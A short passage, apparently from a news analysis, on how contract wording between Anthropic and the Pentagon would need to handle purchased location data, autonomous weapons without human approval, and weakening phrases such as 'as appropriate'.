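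The wording on purchased data would matter most, because the February talks failed over it. If a contract banned "mass surveillance" but let the Pentagon run Claude on location records from a data broker, Anthropic would be conceding what it refused to concede in February. The weapons clause would have to apply even where Pentagon policy allows a weapon to attack without human approval. Phrases such as "as appropriate", which Anthropic rejected in February, would weaken either ban.
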